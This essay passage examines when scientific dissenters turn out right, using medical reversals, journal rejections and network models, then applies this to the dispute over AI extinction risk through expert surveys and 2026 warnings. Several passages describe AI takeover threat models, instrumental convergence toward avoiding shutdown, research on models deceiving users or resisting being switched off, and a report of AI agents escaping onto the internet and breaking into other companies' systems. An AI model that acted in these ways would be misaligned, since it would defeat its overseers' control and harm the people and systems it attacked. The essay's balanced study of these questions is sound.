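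Some of the reversals are convincing. Doctors used to give stroke patients thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more harm than good. Other reversals rest on weaker evidence. The trial that counted against the sleeping pill zopiclone had 16 patients on the drug and 12 on a placebo. A trial of yearly mammograms from about the age of 40 found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a margin of error from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed this as a reversal because the benefit was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a useful benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of their 396 reversals. If only those count, about 13% of established practices failed.

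A practice could also count as "established" without expert agreement. The researchers accepted any practice that appeared in guidelines or that doctors or patients demonstrably used outside trials, so their list includes wearable fitness trackers for weight loss.

These trials vindicate dissenters who doubted that a common treatment worked. Linus Pauling and John Lykoudis offered new treatments, so the reversals provide no base rate for people like them. If one in eight of the established practices that reach a trial fails, someone who doubts such a practice starts with odds of 1 to 7 of being right. In the invented example of the two physicists, a confirmed error raised a dissenter's chance of being right from 2% to 29%. The same evidence would raise this doubter's chance to 74%.

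### What leading journals turn away

Nobody has comparable figures for people who propose a new theory against the experts. To get them, researchers would have to list dissenting claims before anyone knew the outcome, then follow every one for decades. Journals' records of the papers they reject are the nearest thing to such a list.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The study measured a paper's quality by how often other scientists cited it. By that measure the editors and reviewers did fairly well. Papers with poor reviews attracted fewer citations than papers with good ones, and papers that editors rejected without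 review attracted fewer than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* objects that this proves very little. The journals accepted 6.2% of submissions, so if the top 14 papers had the same chance as the others, the journals would reject all of them about 40% of the time (0.938¹⁴ ≈ 0.41). This is a good reply to anyone who says that editors are biased against outstanding work, but it doesn't show that they can recognise it. If editors had accepted the best papers at four times the usual rate, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been about 2%. So the result fits editors who could tell weak papers from decent ones but were not much better than chance at picking out the best.

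Citations are also a crude measure. A paper can be cited often because it describes a handy method, and a good paper may suit a specialist journal better. Few of these manuscripts were probably dissents in the sense that Wegener's book was.

Other studies suggest that a rejection contains a little information. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected papers later received on average 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. But selective journals make most of these decisions quickly. Editors at *Science* reject about 80% of submissions before peer review, according to a University of Vermont announcement of an analysis of five years of the journal's records. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they independently screened the same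 submissions.

A famous journal that rejects 94% of its submissions will reject most papers of every kind, so a rejection is weak evidence against dissenters and equally weak evidence that an establishment is suppressing them. Juan Miguel Campanario collected cases in which editors or referees had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize. These cases show that such mistakes happen, but not how often, because Campanario started from the winners and his collection doesn't include the rejected papers that deserved rejection.

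### After a famous scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck believed that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea on biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a computer program that groups papers by subject to define the small subfields in which each had worked, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived.

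After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everybody else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the increase had offset the decline. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% of all biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the new authors came from other fields, and the growth was in papers that cited nothing from the existing subfield. The pattern was similar when the star died suddenly, so it doesn't seem to come from scientists preparing for an expected death.

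Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept people out by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. After a star died, though, fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's former collaborators controlled funding or publication.

The study by Azoulay and colleagues is good evidence that worthwhile work sometimes waits until a star scientist has died. While the star is alive, nobody has proposed that work and nobody has rejected it, so even a careful count of dissenters would miss it. The study doesn't show that older scientists refuse to change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than beginners. Nor does the study show that the newcomers rejected the star's views or were right to do so,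 since citations measure influence, not correctness.

### Why a field might need people who are probably wrong

Dissenters can be useful to a field even if they are probably wrong, because they keep testing ideas everybody else has dropped. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a computer model of this in a 2010 paper on what he called transient diversity.

In a simplified version of the model, doctors know that the established treatment cures 50% of patients. A new treatment cures 55%, but nobody knows that. Each doctor has an estimate of the new treatment's success rate, which works like a memory of past patients. In every round, each doctor gives all her patients whichever treatment she currently thinks is better. She then updates her estimate with her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. The rounds continue until the doctors settle on one treatment.

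Doctors who overrate the new treatment keep using it, so they soon find out how good it is. If every doctor underrates it, nobody uses it, so no new results come in and the mistake is permanent.

Suppose only two doctors in a group, Anna and Ben, favour the new treatment, and each starts out as if they had seen it cure 12 of 20 patients. Each tries it on ten more people and is unlucky. Anna cures two, and Ben cures four. If everybody shares results, Anna and Ben both now have 18 cures in 40 patients (45%), so they go back to the old treatment and nobody tries the new one again. If they do not hear from each other, Anna has 14 cures in 30 (47%) and gives up, but Ben has 16 in 30 (53%) and carries on. His later patients will probably do better, and in time his results can persuade his neighbours.

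Zollman found that groups in which everyone communicates with everyone agree faster than sparsely connected groups, but are more likely to agree on the worse treatment. Stubbornness can also protect a group, because doctors with extreme opinions keep testing their favourite treatment after a run of bad luck. But doctors who are both stubborn and poorly connected may disagree indefinitely. A group does best if its disagreement lasts long enough for the doctors to test both treatments and then ends.

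Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor asked in 2017 how much this result depends on the numbers put into the model. They found that communication did harm only when there were few scientists, their samples were small and the two treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, sharing results freely did no harm and was quicker.

An unlucky run is less likely to make a better treatment look worse than the old one when the trial is larger or the treatments differ more. If the new treatment cures 55% of patients, a trial of ten people has a 26% chance of curing fewer than half of them. With 100 people the chance is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is less than 0.1%. If the new treatment cures 70%, the chance is only about 5% even in a trial of ten. The model therefore gives little reason to worry about a large field that runs big trials of treatments with very different effects.

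Zollman's main historical example was Eddy Palmer's ulcer study, which no longer fits well because most researchers had dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. In a suitable case, the field must have abandoned the better theory, and must have done so mainly because misleading results had spread widely, not because of dogmatism or bias. They think even the first condition is rarely met, and besides ulcers they name only Mendel's genetics and continental drift. Usually some scientists keep supporting the better theory, and it remains controversial. They conclude that the model shows what could happen but does not yet justify advice on how much scientists should communicate.

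They also point out that a paper everybody reads reaches the people who might notice its mistakes. Zollman's doctors can't notice mistakes, because they only count cures and never ask whether a colleague has made one. So the model covers bad luck but not faulty methods, such as Palmer's choice of stain. Real readers can miss such faults too, and Palmer's result stood for decades.

Radomski and colleagues' list of abandoned theories has a selection effect of its own. All three theories on it came back. If a field dropped a correct theory and never returned to it, nobody would know to include it.

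## What the cases are used to show about AI risk

People who compare themselves with Wegener or Marshall assume that most experts disagree with them. Both sides of the dispute about artificial intelligence have made that assumption. Some people fear that advanced AI systems will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they complain that the industry won't listen. Others find this far-fetched and complain that panic has spread to governments and the press. Which side is dissenting depends on what AI researchers believe.

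### What AI researchers have believed

The worry that machines will take control is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect it to happen at some stage, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. Few researchers took the idea further. In the early 2000s its main advocates were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who worked outside the universities. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the field's long-term future. Its members reported overall scepticism about a large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, so anyone who predicted extinction that year was clearly a dissenter.

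Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reported a survey of 170 people, conducted in 2012 and 2013. On average, they gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity. But many of them had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on building human-level AI. The 29 who came from a list of the field's most cited authors gave 8% on average.

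In 2017 Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that nobody would claim a scientific consensus in favour of Bostrom's theories, but that claiming one against them was also indefensible. He noted that the idea had become a mostly accepted part of the field in only about ten years. Accepting an idea as respectable falls far short of vindicating it, but Alexander's judgement still describes the surveys well.

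| Date | Who answered | Typical chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | 18% (average) |
| 2016 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 5% (median) |
| 2022 and 2023 | 738 and then 2,778 conference and journal authors | 5% or 10%, depending on wording (median) |
| February 2026 | 59 people at a summit on existential risk | 25% before 2100 (median) |
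| May–June 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | 2% to 10% by 2100, depending on the speed of progress (median) |

The questions differ, so the rows do not form a trend. The summit's figure mainly shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. In the 2026 expert panel, "disaster" means an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

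Experts disagree widely around these medians. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed 1,321 answers from the 2023 survey to a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. A layman who asks a chatbot may therefore think that the experts agree.

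Critics also distrust the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts ran, to effective altruism, a charitable movement that treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied. Question wording also affects the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023 that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, while those who gave it as "1 in X" had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

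Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, to avoid suggesting an answer. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of the worries were more immediate than extinction. This is good evidence about what is on researchers' minds, but it does not contradict the 5%, because a researcher can think first of disinformation and still put the chance of extinction at one in twenty.

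### The alarm of 2026

Some recent warnings have come from people who build the systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. In September, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) identifies him as Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, and gives the period as the next decade. Klainerman also lists estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the chance at about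 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

Later that month Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern AI methods, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that by November Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. It also includes a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

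Petitions and interviews can't establish a consensus, because nobody counts the people who decline to take part. Campaigners for AI controls disagree about whether one exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the other 62% gave less. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also supports controls, yet it predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

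In December 2026 there is no consensus on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The nearest thing to a majority view is that catastrophe is unlikely but far from impossible, and people dissent from this in both directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom above 95%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Bengio, puts it below 0.01%. More than nine in ten of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave lower figures than Yudkowsky's. LeCun's view has more support, since at least one in twenty answered zero.

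### Lead, Chernobyl and prophecies of doom

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky founded, use leaded petrol and the Chernobyl reactor as examples of experts and industries that failed to prevent disaster.

Leaded petrol is a good match for the earlier cases of vindicated dissent. In 1925, after the additive had killed workers who made it, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would poison drivers and city-dwellers too slowly for anyone to notice. Robert Kehoe, whose research the industry paid for, answered that everyone has some lead in the body, even farmers far from any road, so a moderate amount must be natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were about 100 times the natural ones, and that Kehoe's farmers had been contaminated as well.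 Patterson had named a definite mistake, other chemists could check it, and governments eventually banned the additive. But everybody already knew that lead was a poison, and the dispute was about the dose, whereas nobody has yet seen the AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Chernobyl is a closer parallel in one respect, because the process ran away faster than people could react. In April 1986 the operators pressed the shutdown button during a test, and the graphite-tipped control rods briefly raised the reactor's power instead of lowering it. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another reactor in 1983 but, like the bankers who knew the faults of their models, did not act on the warning. However, the physics of a nuclear runaway was well understood, while an AI runaway is still a conjecture.

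Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the experts' disagreement. In an online supplement to the book, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they write that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war threatened a global catastrophe, whereas the three Turing Award winners are split two to one over AI. They take this as a sign that the field is still like alchemy. An immature field is normally safe, they argue, since physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter could not have built a bomb. But AI developers can make their systems more powerful without understanding them, because they train them on data instead of designing them part by part.

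The argument is sound but limited. If nobody understands a technology, nobody is entitled to promise that it is safe, but the same ignorance counts against anyone who is more than 95% sure that it is deadly. Experts in such a poorly understood field would split in much the same way whether the danger was real or not, so the split alone is weak evidence about the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares also advise readers to judge the arguments themselves and to treat any explanation of why experts disagree as "an afterthought". This is surprising from Yudkowsky, whose earlier *Inadequate Equilibria* was largely about such explanations. It is good advice for readers who can follow the arguments, but it gives other readers no basis for judging them.

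Critics answer by pointing to past predictions of doom that failed. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In about 1999, when Yudkowsky was around 20, he expected nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to destroy humanity unless somebody built a superintelligent AI first. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, cited this prediction as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky on AI.

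The nanotechnology forecast is fair evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, though he made it when he was very young and has since changed his mind about a good deal, including whether to hurry towards superintelligence. It is not evidence against Hinton or Bengio, who reached their views separately. The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is also less telling than it looks, because nobody would be alive to count a correct one. This selection effect does not apply to predictions of smaller disasters, whose record is mixed, since Ehrlich was wrong and Henderson was right.

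### Rutherford's moonshine

A favourite story in this debate concerns Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and, while crossing a street, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases two more neutrons that can split further atoms. Many versions say he had the idea the next day.

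The speech and its date are well documented, because *The Times* reported it on 12 September. The timing of Szilard's idea rests on recollections he recorded decades later, in which he did not give an exact day. He certainly had the idea by 1934, when he applied for patents. Rutherford was also partly right, because the experiments he was discussing, which fired particles at atoms, do use far more energy than they release.

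Szilard had found a specific gap in the expert view. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them, and a reaction that produced more neutrons than it consumed would sustain itself. But he did not know of an element that would behave this way. His first candidate, beryllium, was wrong, and German chemists did not discover that uranium could split until December 1938. He had also assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, so an outsider in 1936 could not have checked his reasoning.

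The story shows that a great expert can wrongly call something impossible and be proved wrong within five or six years. Like the other famous cases, it does not show how often this happens.

### The minority who kept working on neural networks

AI has its own case of vindicated dissent, and the dissenters are now on both sides of the argument about AI risk. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. In the 1990s and 2000s most specialists in machine learning lost interest in networks with many layers. They thought that training would get stuck on poor solutions, and they preferred methods such as the support vector machine, which is guaranteed to find the best solution of its own kind and usually did at least as well as networks on the small data sets of the time. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working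 on networks. In 2007 the organisers of the field's main conference turned down a workshop on the subject, so the group held an unofficial one nearby.

The dissenters published their explanation of the experts' error early. In a 2007 paper, Bengio and LeCun argued that the popular methods were too shallow because they judged a new case largely by its resemblance to stored examples. One of their illustrations was the task of telling whether an odd number of switches is on. With 20 switches there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns. Flipping any one switch changes the answer, so resemblance to a known pattern doesn't help, and a shallow method needs on the order of a million examples. A method with many layers can compare the first two switches, then compare the result with the third, and so on, finishing in 19 steps. Bengio and LeCun thought that recognising objects or understanding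 speech was more like this task than their colleagues supposed.

In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a public contest in identifying objects in photographs. Their network failed on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Within a few years nearly the whole field had moved to deep networks.

Depth was part, but not all, of what the majority had missed. Hinton later listed four things that had held networks back: the data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had set the starting strengths of the connections badly, and they had used the wrong kind of unit. The last two were the dissenters' own mistakes, and the first two made the majority's scepticism reasonable in 2000. An outsider could not have settled the matter then by running both methods, because the results would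 have been close. By 2012 the contest had settled it publicly, using test images that no entrant could see in advance.

This record is a reason to listen to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun about what neural networks may become able to do. It supports the warnings about AI risk much less, because LeCun has the same record and thinks the warnings are wrong. A two-to-one split among three people who trained in the same tradition is very weak evidence. Being right about how to build something is also different from being right about whether people can control it, though the builders know better than most how little anyone understands about what happens inside a trained network.

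Hinton's independent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%. He usually quotes 10 to 20% to allow for the opinions of colleagues who disagree, an adjustment Lewis would approve of.

### The tests applied to the worriers

People who think that researchers underrate the danger of AI name several errors, including unfamiliarity with safety concepts. One such concept is instrumental convergence, safety researchers' prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. In one survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned knew the least about safety concepts.

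An outsider can check this claim, which makes it better than a charge of bias. But the correlation could run the other way, since people who are already worried read more about the subject. Believers in homeopathy know its vocabulary better than most people. A fairer test would expose sceptics to the arguments and see whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in 2023 with 22 forecasters and experts. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks working through each other's reasons, but neither changed its view much. Ignorance of the arguments may explain the opinions of many ordinary researchers, but it cannot explain the disagreement between those informed groups.

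The charge that money blinds the companies' staff to the danger is weaker. If it were true, we would expect employees to play the danger down, yet more than a thousand of them signed the July statement. Sceptics make the opposite charge, that companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products seem powerful, so here too complaints about money do not help a listener choose between the sides.

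The worriers also complain that developers cannot reliably control what they train. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that last summer AI agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet and by July were breaking into other companies' systems. These incidents confirm that developers could lose control of particular systems. A sceptic can reply that breaking into computers is far less than killing everyone, so the confirmed error need not change the conclusion.

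The people most worried about AI have also made shorter-term forecasts that outsiders could score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly about right. So their worry did not come with the wild overestimates of progress that critics often assume. This doesn't mean they are right about what happens next.

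### The tests applied to the sceptics

The sceptics also have an error theory, and part of it has already failed. In 2023 LeCun argued that language models of the current kind were doomed because they write one small piece of text at a time and each piece may be wrong. If each piece has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n pieces contains no mistakes is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error and 1,000 pieces, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. On this reasoning, models should almost always fail at long tasks. By the end of 2025 AI agents were completing software tasks that take a programmer hours, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of new mathematical results that its models had produced. The formula assumes that a mistake can never be corrected, but newer models often find and correct their own.

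LeCun's claim was specific, dated and checkable with a calculator, so it passes two of the three tests, but it fails the third because the error it named was not real. Its failure removes one reason to think that dangerous systems are far off. It does not affect his other main argument, that a wish to dominate comes from human evolution and not from intelligence. People worried about AI risk answer that argument with instrumental convergence, which requires no such wish. Their answer assumes that AI systems will pursue goals steadily enough for the logic to apply, and researchers still disagree about how far present systems do.

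Two researchers who call themselves AI optimists put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. They think more worried people are wrong to compare training an AI system to the evolution of animals or the upbringing of a child. Developers can inspect and alter every connection in a network, a power no parent has over a child. Outsiders can test part of this argument by checking whether developers can predict what a network will do by looking inside it.

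Klainerman, a mathematician, criticises a different step. He writes that spectacular results in mathematics do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He is right, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research could supply the missing evidence. But his objection does not settle whether the worriers' conclusion is true, much as Jeffreys's objection to the forces Wegener proposed did not settle whether the continents had moved.

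### A safety claim that outsiders could partly check

A company's claim about its current models is easier to examine than a forecast for the century. Anthropic stated that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

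A layman can read both documents and see that they agree about the risk in July but disagree about the reasons. The reasons matter more for the future, since limited capability protects less as the models improve. A layman can't check all the evidence, however, because Anthropic showed METR examples that it left out of the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

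As with the triple-A ratings, critics can show that a promise of safety lacks support without proving that disaster is coming. METR's review shows this for any claim stronger than the one Anthropic made. It doesn't change the 5% and 95% estimates for later systems.

### Where the comparison with past cases breaks down

The earlier disputes were about things that already existed. Women were dying in Vienna, the continents had moved, and the bacteria were in the stomach. Most AI forecasts are about systems that nobody has built, and what those systems are like will depend partly on how people respond to the forecasts. If governments impose strict controls and nothing bad happens, people who were worried will say the controls worked, and sceptics will say they were unnecessary.

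No trial can settle the question in time, either. The ulcer trials could compare treated patients with untreated ones, but there is only one human population, and in the worst case everyone would die. Experiments on present models can show whether they deceive their users or resist being switched off, but both sides can dispute how far the results apply to much stronger systems.

Waiting would test some forecasts much better than others. Suppose someone thinks Williams's view and the view that the risk is negligible are equally likely. Williams gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years without regulation, and so a 30% chance of survival. If three unregulated years pass safely, the odds for his view fall from 1:1 to 0.3:1, or from 50% to about 23%. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is much harder to discredit. Ten safe years would lower its probability only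 from 50% to about 47%, because a safe decade was 90% likely under that forecast.

This makes moderate warnings almost impossible to refute from experience, which sceptics reasonably dislike. It also means that waiting for vindication would teach the cautious very little before they needed to know. Wegener's critics could wait fifty years because nobody's life depended on the answer, but delay in accepting Semmelweis's findings put patients' lives at risk.

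### Precaution without belief

Many people who favour restraint argue that even a small chance of losing everything justifies considerable trouble to avoid it, though they do not think disaster is likely. At 5%, the median of the 2023 survey, the expected loss from extinction is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million lives, even without counting future generations. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe denied there had been any such probability, saying ignition was impossible. If Compton's limit is a fair guide, a 5% risk is about 17,000 times too high.

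Biologists once acted on this kind of reasoning. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, in case they created a dangerous germ. The biologists complied, met at Asilomar in 1975 and resumed most of the work under strict rules. According to AI Impacts, Berg later said that the committee members had believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. In 2007 he concluded that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution had still been sensible because they had no data to go on.

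An outsider can take this view without knowing whether Hinton or LeCun is right, or finding the error in either man's reasoning, as long as neither side can show that the other is certainly wrong. The July statement by company employees follows this reasoning, asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down in case the world needs them. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. That majority is compatible with a median risk of 5%.

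The best reply is that precaution also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means about 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the people now alive. This calculation again ignores future generations, and it implies that a year's pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A pause could easily do that if the risk is roughly 5% and researchers use the time to make real progress on safety, but it could not if the true risk is one in a million. The experiment with percentages and "1 in X" shows how unreliable such small estimates are.

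A pause might also increase the danger, because if only the careful companies stop, careless ones will build the most powerful systems. Berg's committee asked a small community of scientists, most of whom depended on the same public funders, to put off some experiments for less than a year. AI companies have rivals in other countries and trillions of dollars at stake. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer a slower pace, and that both doubted that an international agreement was feasible.
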